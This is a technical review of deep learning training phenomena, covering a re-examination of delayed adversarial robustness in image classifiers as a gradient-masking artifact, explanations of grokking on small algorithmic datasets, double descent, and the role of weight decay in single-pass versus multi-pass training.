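Humayun and colleagues estimated how many borders lie near an image by counting the neurons that were on for some points around it and off for others. They typically used 50 points at a distance of 0.005 from the image. This count, called local complexity, usually fell at first, rose while the network fitted its data, and fell again late in training. Two-dimensional slices of the input space showed borders moving away from the images and gathering near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The team called this region migration and thought it caused the robustness,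 because a network should respond smoothly to small changes inside a large linear region.

They acknowledged that they could not explain why the migration came so late. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) nevertheless used the finding to motivate a theory linking the density of regions to robustness.

### Repeating the runs with other optimizers and other attacks

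Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog of Radboud University published their re-examination of this effect, *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, on December 1, 2026. They reproduced the late rise in robustness to PGD attacks with a four-layer network, 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 MNIST images. They then changed the optimizer, the numerical precision and the attack.

The first runs trained on mean squared error, a loss that involves no softmax, for 10 million updates. One used Adam with its usual epsilon of 10⁻⁸, and another raised Adam's epsilon to 10⁻⁴. A third used AMSGrad, a variant of Adam from *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019). AMSGrad divides by the largest value that the running estimate of the squared gradient has ever reached:

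vₜᵐᵃˣ = max(vₜ₋₁ᵐᵃˣ, vₜ)

The rest of Adam's update stays the same. Suppose √v once stood at 0.01 and has since fallen to 10⁻⁷. With a learning rate of 0.001, default Adam now multiplies the averaged gradient by about 9,000. With an Adam epsilon of 10⁻⁴ the multiplier is about 10, and with AMSGrad it is 0.1. (Adam is still the more common choice, as *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) points out, although AMSGrad has better theoretical guarantees.)

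With default Adam, the loss became very unstable, PGD robustness rose, and the network's ordinary accuracy fell. Many neurons also died, outputting zero for every training image. The other two runs stayed stable and showed no delayed robustness.

The next two runs trained on cross-entropy for a million updates, one in 32-bit precision and the other in 64-bit. The 32-bit run had loss spikes, dying neurons and a late rise in PGD robustness, all while softmax collapse was frequent. None of this happened in the 64-bit run. Ten repeats with different seeds for the data and the initial weights gave consistent results, as did ten repeats of the squared-error comparison.

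The Radboud researchers also used two stronger attacks. ScaledPGD is ordinary PGD, except that it first shrinks the logits so that no two differ by more than 20. If the logits are 240, 90 and 0 and the first answer is correct, the probabilities of both wrong answers underflow to zero in float32, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Scaling turns the logits into 20, 7.5 and 0, which gives the second answer a probability of about 0.000004, and float32 can represent that.

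The other was AutoAttack+, the more compute-intensive version of Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a ratio of logit differences as its loss, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. A third searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack+ on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured lower robustness than the original paper had reported.

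| Network and training loss | Setting | Late rise under PGD | What a stronger attack left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squared error | Adam's epsilon 10⁻⁸ | yes | much less, but some |
| | Adam's epsilon 10⁻⁴ | no | no rise to test |
| | AMSGrad | no | no rise to test |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 32-bit | yes | much less, but some |
| | 64-bit | no | no rise to test |
| ResNet18, squared error | Adam's epsilon 10⁻⁸ | small and noisy | almost nothing |
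| | AMSGrad | smaller and steadier | almost nothing |
| ResNet18, cross-entropy | 32-bit | large and sudden | almost nothing |
| | 64-bit | large and sudden, but later | almost nothing |

### How two faults combine

Long training can leave a network with input gradients that are zero or point in a poor direction. A gradient-based attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) then fails, and the researcher mistakes the failure for robustness. The damaged gradients and the weak attack would each be easier to notice alone. A stronger attack would have exposed the damaged gradients, and PGD would have worked reasonably well on a network with healthy gradients.

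The interventions partly separate the effects of the training from those of the attack. AMSGrad changes only the training, and it prevented the late rise on MNIST. ScaledPGD changes only the attack, and it removed most of the apparent robustness from already trained networks. The precision experiment is harder to interpret because it used the chosen precision for both training and attack.

Plain SGD on squared error reached a very low loss over 20 million updates, with no instability and no gain in PGD robustness. On cross-entropy, PGD robustness still rose slowly, along with the number of softmax collapse errors. PGD can therefore fail without an unstable optimizer, because growing logits are enough.

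With squared error, the experiments show that Adam's oversized steps cause the apparent robustness, but not exactly how those steps make the gradients useless to PGD. Dead neurons are probably part of the explanation, since a neuron stuck at zero passes no gradient back to the pixels.

Region migration on MNIST also seems to depend on unstable training. With AMSGrad, local complexity around the training images rose smoothly and then leveled off instead of falling late in training. It was also stable in the 64-bit run. Dying neurons would lower local complexity by themselves, because a neuron that is off for every nearby point creates no region border there. But they can't explain the whole fall, because in the 32-bit run local complexity dropped sharply before the neurons died.

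The researchers also argue that "grokking" is a poor label for the effect. Higher precision helps grokking by preventing softmax collapse, as Prieto and colleagues had found, but it removes or postpones delayed robustness.

### Why 64-bit precision only delayed the effect in the ResNet

Float64 only postpones softmax collapse. Underflow, for example, requires a gap of about 745 between logits instead of the 103 in float32, but a network can still reach that if its logits grow fast enough or training lasts long enough. PGD still worked on the MNIST network after a million updates, although the network's rounding errors were increasing steadily.

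In a ResNet the logits grow much faster. Each block adds its output to its own input through a shortcut connection. If the input and output vary independently and by the same amount, the variance doubles at every block, so it would grow 256-fold over the eight blocks of a ResNet18. Normalization usually limits this growth, but the Radboud researchers left it out to match the 2024 setup. Their ResNet's logits exceeded the limits of both formats within a million updates.

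This also suggests another explanation for a 2024 result. Humayun and colleagues found that batch normalization prevented or greatly delayed the late robustness, and they argued that it keeps region borders close to the data. But batch normalization also keeps the network's internal values small, which would leave PGD with usable gradients.

### The robustness that remains

On MNIST, the networks that had gone through loss spikes kept some robustness even under AutoAttack+ and ScaledPGD. Humayun and colleagues had also reported in an appendix that robustness to AutoAttack rose late in training.

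The remainder could still be a measurement error. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) describes models that resisted even some of AutoAttack's gradient-based parts, which it attributes to the same kind of gradient failure. ScaledPGD's cap of 20 prevents underflow but is above the float32 rounding threshold of 16.6, so the correct answer's gradient can still vanish when every other logit is far below the correct one. Formal verification would be a better test because it can prove that no change within the radius alters the answer.

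Alternatively, the Radboud researchers suggest that the spikes could make the network slightly more robust, because each one kills neurons and leaves what is in effect a smaller network. They have not tested this hypothesis.

There is also evidence of late robustness at smaller radii. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) observed it under AutoAttack in several architectures, including a ResNet18 and small transformers. They link it to a few extremely large internal values that push the data away from region borders. Zeroing the four largest in a small vision transformer cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 40% to 22%, while zeroing four random ones barely changed that share.

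However, their radius for the ResNet18 was 0.0025, which is 24 times smaller than 0.06 and less than one brightness step in an ordinary image. They also ran a lighter AutoAttack than the standard one, with 10 steps per gradient attack instead of 100. Since they trained every network with Adam, their results can't show whether the effect would survive stable training. The results do count against the prediction in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* that modern architectures with shortcuts and normalization will show no delayed robustness under strong attacks, because the transformers had both features.

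A real delay is possible in principle. *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression* (Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) trained a single linear classifier with gradient descent and found that its robustness to PGD also appeared late in training. The direction of the weights settled early, but the bias term, which shifts the decision boundary, kept moving at a rate that shrank in proportion to 1/t. Attacked points lie close to the boundary, so a small shift changes many of the predictions. PGD is reliable here because the gradient in a linear model always points in the most damaging direction.

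The 2024 team continued to treat delayed robustness as real in *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), which came out well before the re-examination. They attribute it to the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, whose rows they expect to line up with the training points. One of their experiments tested robustness with random noise, which cannot fail because of bad gradients but is a much milder test than an attack. Humayun and colleagues helped the Radboud researchers reproduce the original results, but they do not appear to have published a reply to the re-examination in the few days since it came out.

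## Grokking on a fraction of a small dataset

Grokking is better supported than delayed robustness, since it still occurs after the numerical repair that removes slingshots. But the length of the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing depends on almost every choice in the setup, and some changes eliminate it.

### The original experiment

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Division by zero has no answer, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Every number was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The network was trained using Adam without weight decay for a million updates, or roughly 110,000 passes over the training half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 updates. Test accuracy barely improved before 100,000 updates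 and approached 100% only near the end.

The team normally used a weight decay of 1.0 and a tenth of this budget. Here they used no weight decay and extended the budget "for emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". The famous thousandfold delay is therefore an extreme case chosen for illustration.

They measured the effect of the data fraction on a different table, which has 14,400 entries, one for each ordered pair of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. When the training set was 25% to 30% of this table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. Compounded from 30% down to 25%, that makes grokking take roughly five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With larger fractions, the training and test curves rose much closer together. Grokking with a long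 delay therefore happens only in a narrow range of fractions, just above the smallest from which the network can generalize.

### Why the amount of data matters

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this band as a competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. One memorizes, much like a lookup table. The other computes the answer by a general rule, which Nanda and colleagues had worked out for modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The rule treats numbers as angles. For addition modulo 113, the logit for each candidate answer c is roughly a sum of terms of the form

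cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer, so the rule works on pairs that the network never trained on.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Cross-entropy rewards large logits and weight decay penalizes large weights, so training gradually moves weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. Memorization needs larger weights with each new training example, but the general rule does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient and grokking does not happen.

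The team tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained some networks on random labels. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used the general rule did not. The theory also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize, which the team called ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on a small subset, and found that test accuracy fell to nearly zero once the subset was small enough. As predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

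They also looked for networks that generalize only partially, in 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12% to 16% of the table). At least six runs settled at a middling test accuracy, 83% in one case. The theory had allowed for this outcome but didn't require it, so ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory.

The account assumes that the general circuit is slower to learn but doesn't explain why. It also relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and suggest that gradient descent itself weakly favors efficient circuits.

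### Weight decay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, derived how the delay should depend on weight decay. They argue that networks generalize best when the norm of their weights is near some value w_c. Suppose a network fits its training data with a larger norm w₀. The gradient is then almost zero, and only weight decay still moves the weights:

w(t) ≈ w₀ exp(−λt), which reaches w_c at t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / λ

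Here λ is the weight decay coefficient and t is the number of updates times the learning rate. Halving λ should double the delay. Liu and colleagues found that this relation held over about two orders of magnitude in a transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113.

The results of *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* allow a separate check. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, the last column should be constant.

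| Weight decay | Updates until grokking | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |

The product varies by only about 20% as weight decay goes from 0.1 to 0.5. At 1.0, grokking takes longer than the rule predicts, perhaps because such strong decay starts to interfere with learning.

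Too much weight decay prevents grokking. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every Adam run on addition modulo 31 grokked with a weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.003. Without decay, none grokked within 15,000 epochs, and at 0.01 the networks could not fit the training set. The useful range varies with the network and the optimizer. A weight decay of 1.0 is standard for transformers trained with AdamW, but a 12,000-parameter network in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) grokked in 90% of runs at 0.1 and in none at 1.0.

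### Initial weights and lazy training

Ordinary image classifiers don't grok, but Liu and colleagues made one do so by cutting the MNIST training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the initial weights by a constant, which was 9 in their weight decay experiments. They induced weaker forms of grokking on film reviews and molecules in a similar way. The molecule experiment is the cleanest because it compared normal initial weights with weights three times larger, without weight decay in either run, and only the larger weights produced a delay.

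They also removed grokking from modular addition by starting a transformer with slightly smaller weights and rescaling them after every update to keep the weight norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

These experiments show that the scale of the weights matters, but not that the norm itself is the cause. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that in many common networks, multiplying every weight by the same factor multiplies all the logits by a constant and leaves the answers unchanged. Such a network can therefore represent the same classifiers at every norm. If some norms go with better generalization, the reason must be how training proceeds at those norms.

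Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer such a reason. Suppose a network multiplies its output by a large constant. Tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the training labels, and for tiny changes the network f is nearly linear in its weights w:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In this lazy regime, the network only learns to combine the features that its random initial weights w₀ provide. If these features don't suit the task, it can fit the training examples without generalizing. Test performance improves when training enters the rich regime, where the features themselves adapt. Large initial weights have the same effect as a large output scale, which would explain the *Omnigrok* results.

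The account also explains why grokking requires a moderate amount of data. To learn a quadratic function of D inputs, one of the tasks studied, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. Grokking can occur between these limits, where there is too little data for the lazy solution to generalize but enough to learn a better one.

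To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues varied the output scale without changing the initial weights. Lowering the output scale eliminated the delay on the *Omnigrok* version of MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW. They also found that a small network trained on addition modulo 23, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, grokked while its weight norm rose. Grokking therefore requires neither a falling norm nor an adaptive optimizer.

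The lazy-to-rich account fills one gap in the circuit account by giving a reason why the general solution arrives late. But the two accounts aren't fully reconciled. Varma and colleagues expect that something other than large initial weights slows the general circuit in algorithmic tasks.

Lyu and colleagues proved a version of the transition for a broad class of smooth networks. If the initial weights are α times a fixed starting point, weight decay shrinks them roughly as α exp(−λt) while their direction barely changes. The network stays lazy until the factor α is used up, at about

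t ≈ (1/λ) log α

after which it soon leaves the lazy regime. Their own example, a two-layer network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, shows the scale of the delay. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001, decay alone needs five million updates to shrink the weights by a factor of e (about 2.7). The network fitted its training data within a million updates and grokked at around ten million. By the formula, starting with weights 100 times larger would add about 23 million updates. Larger initial weights did delay grokking in their experiments, although the proof itself excludes networks with ReLU neurons like this one.

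The same theory predicts that long training can reduce test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues built a binary classification task that suited the lazy solution but not the later one. In what they called misgrokking, test accuracy reached 100% early and then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance.

### Cross-entropy without weight decay

When Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from their modular addition network, it still generalized, but extremely slowly. Gradient descent at a fixed learning rate would have taken too long to show this, so they divided the learning rate by the current loss and summed the resulting rates to get an equivalent training time. Test accuracy began to rise at a time of about 10¹⁰⁰ and reached 100% at around 10 to the power of 10,000. At the original learning rate of 0.002, even the start of the rise would take about 5 × 10¹⁰² updates.

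The delay is so long because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the logits grow, so the logits increase only about as fast as the logarithm of time. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰ is 230, and that of the time when the rise ends is 23,000. These figures assume exact arithmetic; with standard code, softmax collapse would stop the run long before then.

Squared error gives each output a finite target, so the logits don't have to keep growing. Kumar and colleagues used this loss for the network that grokked while its weight norm rose. That network needed neither weight decay nor an astronomical amount of time. But they also trained it on 90% of a much smaller table with a learning rate of 100, so the loss function is not the only difference.

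The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ applies to full-batch gradient descent, not to cross-entropy in general. Power and colleagues also used cross-entropy without weight decay, and their network needed only a million updates. Adam keeps taking large steps as the gradient shrinks, and mini-batches and slingshots disturb training further.

### A linear model with 101 weights

According to one informal argument, the sudden transition comes from AdamW and would not occur with plain gradient descent. The argument uses a linear model with 101 weights, all starting at zero, and 100 training examples. The prediction for example i is wᵢ + b, where wᵢ is a weight used only for that example and b is a weight shared by all the examples. The target is always 1.

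Two simple solutions fit the data. The memorizing solution sets the 100 individual weights to 1 and b to 0, and has norm 10. The general solution sets b to 1 and the individual weights to 0, and has norm 1. On a new example, whose individual weight is still zero, the model predicts b, so b measures how well it generalizes.

Plain gradient descent generalizes at once. All 100 examples contribute to the gradient for b, which is therefore 100 times larger than the gradient for each wᵢ. The shared weight moves 100 times as fast, and the model fits the data at

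wᵢ = 1/101 ≈ 0.01 and b = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so all 101 weights move at the same speed and the model fits the data at wᵢ = b = 0.5. According to the argument, weight decay then slowly moves AdamW from this half-memorized solution to the smallest-norm solution, where b is 0.99, and this late move is grokking.

The last step is wrong, and the argument's proponent later withdrew it. The gradient for b is still exactly 100 times the others, Adam still cancels that factor, and weight decay shrinks every weight in the same proportion. So as long as the gradients stay well above Adam's epsilon, all the weights remain equal and full-batch AdamW never groks on this problem.

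Mini-batches make a difference from the start of training, not after a delay. With batches of 10, each individual weight gets a gradient in only a tenth of the updates. Its average gradient is about a third of the gradient's typical size, so the weight moves about a third as fast as b, and b ends up near 0.76.

The example shows that the optimizer can affect which of several perfect fits a network reaches. It doesn't show that AdamW causes late transitions, and experiments by Kumar and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues show that they can occur with gradient descent instead. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that even linear regression can grok when trained by gradient descent with weight decay. Gradient updates don't change the weights in directions that the training data leave undetermined, so only weight decay can shrink the initial weights' components there, which takes time proportional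 to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

Individual weights like those in the example also suggest how the encoding of the data can matter. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) induced grokking on algorithmic datasets by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information, plausibly because such dimensions make the training examples easy to tell apart and so to memorize. They also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, two statistical methods that use no neural network.

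### What the graph shows

The standard plot makes grokking look more sudden than it is. The best-known graph from Power and colleagues has a logarithmic horizontal axis, and test accuracy rises between 100,000 and a million updates. On a linear axis, this rise would fill nine-tenths of the graph's width. Transitions can be much sharper with weight decay.

In the same run, test loss rose from about update 100 to update 100,000 and then fell, so the network was changing a great deal while its accuracy stayed flat. Kumar and colleagues prefer to study the loss because it is what training minimizes.

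Accuracy is an especially doubtful measure when the task is to predict a quantity, because the researcher has to decide how close counts as correct. Liu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 in one such experiment. A different tolerance would change the apparent delay without changing the network.

### Varying several choices at once

Most of these experiments changed one setting at a time. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied data fraction D, weight decay λ, learning rate η and network width H together, in 384 configurations of a small network on two modular tasks. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 grokked within 150,000 updates. The fitted time until grokking was

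T ∝ D^(−2.04) · λ^(−0.64) · η^(−0.50) · H^(−0.27)

Doubling the data makes grokking about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times faster. The formula explains 73% of the variation in log T, and 82% with interactions. One interaction is that weight decay matters less when data is plentiful.

Kataria's exponents don't carry over to other ranges. They imply that going from 30% of the data to 25% should increase the time by a factor of only 1.45, but Power and colleagues measured a five- to eightfold increase. The tasks differ, but Kataria also used no fraction below 30%, and the delay grows fastest near the minimum fraction. The weight decay exponent is shallower than the −1 that *Omnigrok* predicts, probably in part because the fit leaves out runs that failed to grok in time, most of which had little weight decay.

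Kataria also conjectures a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0, below which grokking is suppressed however long training lasts. The evidence is weak, since somewhat under 60% of the runs at 0.1 did grok. If the time to grok is inversely proportional to weight decay, a configuration that needs more than 15,000 updates at 1.0 would need more than 150,000 at 0.1. Training stopped at 150,000 updates, so the boundary may be an artifact of that limit.

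*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) shows how easily the effects of such settings can be mistaken for effects of architecture. In early runs on addition modulo 97, a transformer took 2.18 times as long to grok as a plain network without attention. The transformer's weight decay and learning rate were poorly chosen, and correcting them reduced the ratio to 1.11. The remaining gap is weak evidence of a difference between the architectures, because each was run with five seeds and the transformer's standard deviation was over 22,000 updates.

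The same study concludes that plain four-layer networks consistently fail to grok. In one configuration, they failed on all five seeds. But a four-layer network with the same activation function grokked on all five in another configuration, with triple the learning rate, a quarter of the weight decay and double the width. The failure was therefore specific to the first configuration rather than general to four-layer networks. Because three settings changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them was responsible.

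Even the way a program applies weight decay affects how quickly grokking occurs. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) compares two common versions for gradient descent with momentum. One adds the decay to the gradient, where momentum amplifies it, and the other shrinks the weights separately. With identical coefficients, the first was about 21 times faster. The study also predicted the grokking time to within 2.2% in 36 combinations of weight decay, learning rate and momentum. However, it defined that time by how far one component of the weights had shrunk, which is much easier to predict than test accuracy.

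### Is grokking an artifact?

Pope gives the most dismissive answer in a 2023 review of grokking papers, which Jeffares and van der Schaar cite. Pope considers grokking a minor artifact of optimization that arises when a training setup is bad enough that the network memorizes first, but has just enough regularization to correct this later. Pope also warns that results from such simplified tasks may not carry over to realistic ones. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) similarly describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization.

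The experiments support much of this. More data, a smaller output scale and a suitably constrained weight norm each remove most or all of the delay. Yet the delay isn't an artifact in the sense used here, because Power and colleagues reported it for small algorithmic datasets, not as a property of learning in general. They said it was much more pronounced there than on natural data and noted that it shrinks as the training set grows. A broader claim built on their result, such as that neural networks in general memorize first and generalize later, would be an artifact.

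Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that grokking is real but see little value in explaining it for its own sake, because attempts to find it in realistic settings have so far failed. (Whether it occurs in language-model pretraining is a separate question, which depends on how often the data repeats.) They think such edge cases are useful mainly for testing broad theories of deep learning. Some grokking research has been useful in this way. Researchers predicted ungrokking and misgrokking from theories about which solutions training tends to produce, and experiments showed both.

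Grokking research has also been valuable in ways that don't depend on the delay. The trigonometric rule that Nanda and colleagues found is a real algorithm inside a trained network, and they could track its steady growth while test accuracy was still flat. The rule also occurs in networks trained on plenty of data. To get networks that generalized without memorizing, Varma and colleagues trained on large portions of the table and kept the networks in which the rule accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

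## Many passes over a small dataset compared with a single pass

Grokking needs a long stretch of training in which the loss is near zero on the training data but still high on the test data. A network that sees each example only once can't go through such a stretch, because its training loss is already a measurement on new data. In a single pass, the optimizer draws a batch, computes the loss on it and only then updates the weights. The current weights wₜ owe nothing to that batch, so on average

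batch loss at wₜ = test loss at wₜ

From the second epoch on, this no longer holds. Earlier updates used the same examples, and the network can lower its training loss by memorizing them. (Web text contains many duplicated passages, so a single pass over it satisfies the equation only approximately.)

Modular addition has no real single-pass version, because the whole table fits into fewer than 19 batches of the usual size. Comparing single-pass and many-pass training therefore requires a task with far more data.

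### The Deep Bootstrap comparison

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, trained each network twice, with the same architecture, learning rates and number of updates. One copy made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other made one pass over 5 million. CIFAR-10 is much too small for this, so the team used an image generator to produce 6 million similar pictures and a highly accurate classifier to label them. They named the result CIFAR-5m. They then split the test error into two parts:

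test error with reused data = test error with fresh data + bootstrap error

The bootstrap error is the extra error that comes from reusing examples. The team measured it with a "soft" error, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class. They stopped training both copies of the network once the training error on the reused images fell below 1%.

The difference was small across 500 randomly generated convolutional networks, with the two soft errors often within 3% of each other. The result also held for real photographs of hunting dogs and birds, although the "fresh" data there consisted of nearly eight passes over 155,000 randomly altered images.

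The comparison also suggests that some architectures generalize better because they learn faster from fresh data. A convolutional network did much better on the test set than a fully connected network that could represent all the same functions, although both fitted the 50,000 training images almost perfectly. Its lead was nearly the same when both networks trained on fresh images, where memorizing doesn't help. Researchers usually explain the gap differently, saying that training steers the convolutional network toward a better solution among those that fit the training images perfectly.

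The team listed several exceptions. The bootstrap error was larger for small training sets and without data augmentation (random crops and flips). It can also be large in linear regression and in runs whose test error rises and then falls. The two copies diverged sharply in test loss, though not in test error. With reused data, the weights kept growing and the network became increasingly confident in its answers, including wrong ones.

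The stopping rule matters most for toy experiments, because the disputed behaviors mostly occur after the network has fitted its training set. Before that point, reusing data makes little difference on these image tasks. In the best-known grokking run, 99.9% of the updates come after the point where this comparison stops. That run also uses a small training set, which puts it among the exceptions.

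### Double descent

Training to zero error on a fixed dataset also produces double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises as the model begins to fit noise, and falls again as the model grows further. Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the images mislabeled. Test error peaked at the width where a network could only just fit the training set. They suggest that a network of this size has effectively one way to fit all the training data, and that forcing it to fit the wrong labels damages its other predictions. A larger network can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and training can find one in which the wrong labels do less harm.

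"Deep Double Descent" extends double descent to training time by defining effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. This number increases with epochs as well as model size, so a large network passes the critical point, where the number roughly equals the size of the training set, during training. With 20% wrong labels, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and fell again. A medium-sized network only just reached the critical point, so it did best if training stopped early. Very small networks never reached it and kept improving.

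More data can even hurt performance, because it moves the critical point to larger models. Some transformers were worse at translating German into English after training on 18,000 sentences than after training on 4,000.

Label noise makes these effects more pronounced. With correct labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, although CIFAR-100 still produced a peak without added noise. The experimenters assigned the wrong labels once, so a mislabeled image kept the same wrong label for all 4,000 epochs. In a single pass, a network sees that label once and has little chance to memorize it. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that double descent over training time requires a critical amount of noise, and that early stopping remains effective above a second, higher level.

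Missing regularization is the other condition. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 work, says that the effect appears "when not using early stopping or regularization". Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out why for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared size of the coefficients, much like weight decay. Each direction i in the data adds this much to the expected test error:

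(‖β*‖²λ²/d + σ²γᵢ²) / (γᵢ² + λ)²

Here β* holds the true coefficients, d is the number of inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and γᵢ measures how much the training inputs vary in direction i. Without a penalty, the contribution from direction i becomes σ²/γᵢ², which is very large if the data barely vary in that direction, as happens for some directions when the number of examples is close to d. With the best penalty, λ = dσ²/‖β*‖², the contribution simplifies to σ²/(γᵢ² + λ), which can't exceed σ²/λ.

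The example has d = 500, σ = 0.5 and ‖β*‖ = 1, so the best λ is 125. With 500 training examples, the smallest γᵢ² is typically around 1/500. The direction with that γᵢ² adds roughly 0.25/0.002 = 125 to the test error without the penalty, but only 0.002 with it.

They proved that with this penalty, or a larger one, more data never increases the expected error in this setting. A similar result holds for model size. The proofs assume inputs that vary equally in all directions, and they also constructed a dataset on which, even with the best penalty, more data increases the expected error over some range of dataset sizes. For convolutional networks they had only experiments, in which a well-tuned penalty also removed the peak.

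Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, traced double descent over training time to parts of the network that learn at different speeds. The error from each part falls and then rises, and the sum of these curves has two dips. When they adjusted the learning rates of individual layers in two standard convolutional networks, the second descent disappeared and early stopping gave better results than before. In those networks, long training had been reducing error that better-chosen learning rates would have avoided. This may not hold everywhere, since test error in some of the 2019 runs with 10% label noise ended below its first minimum.

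Double descent is not an artifact in the sense used here, and it is not specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that it also occurs in linear models and random forests, and that researchers had described it about three decades before it became famous. The 2019 team also varied the architecture, optimizer and data, and said under which conditions the effect is strong. But it would be a mistake to expect double descent in ordinary pretraining. A language model on its first pass through trillions of tokens is nowhere near fitting them all, so by the team's account a bigger model should simply do better. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally show no double descent.

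### Weight decay with many passes and with one

Weight decay seems to help with both many passes and a single pass, but for different reasons. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet18 on subsets of CIFAR-5m, making 500 passes over the smallest subset (10,000 images) and one pass over the largest (5 million). Every run had the same number of updates, so weight decay acted equally often in each.

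With hundreds of passes, the network reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but weight decay still lowered the test error. Small weights can't fully explain this, because in related runs on CIFAR-10, networks with the same final training loss and weight norm generalized differently depending on the learning rate earlier in training. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay works by keeping the training loss from reaching zero. The gradients then stay noisy from one mini-batch to the next, and this noise pushes the network toward solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Their experiments fit this conjecture well.

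The single-pass runs had no overfitting to prevent, but weight decay still made training slightly faster and accuracy slightly better. To find out why, the team trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters. Training with an optimizer like Adam depends roughly on the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights, since a step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more. Weight decay raises this ratio by keeping the norm down. When the team removed weight decay and adjusted the learning rate to match the ratio from the run with weight decay throughout training, the loss curve was the same.

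That substitution worked only in float32; in bf16, the adjusted runs diverged partway through. In another experiment, with a learning rate of 0.001 and longer passages of text, all three bf16 seeds diverged without weight decay, while float32 training was stable. Weight decay in large single-pass runs therefore partly compensates for a low-precision number format.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, using models with 1 billion parameters. Each model processed 96 billion tokens, either all different or the same 1 billion repeated 96 times. For ordinary next-token prediction models, removing weight decay made single-pass training converge faster, but over 96 passes it severely worsened both validation loss and benchmark scores.

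The two studies disagree about whether weight decay improves single-pass training. The benefit in the GPT-2 runs was small and appeared only late, as the learning rate fell, so a different schedule or stopping point could hide it. Both studies agree that any benefit of weight decay in a single pass doesn't come from preventing overfitting.

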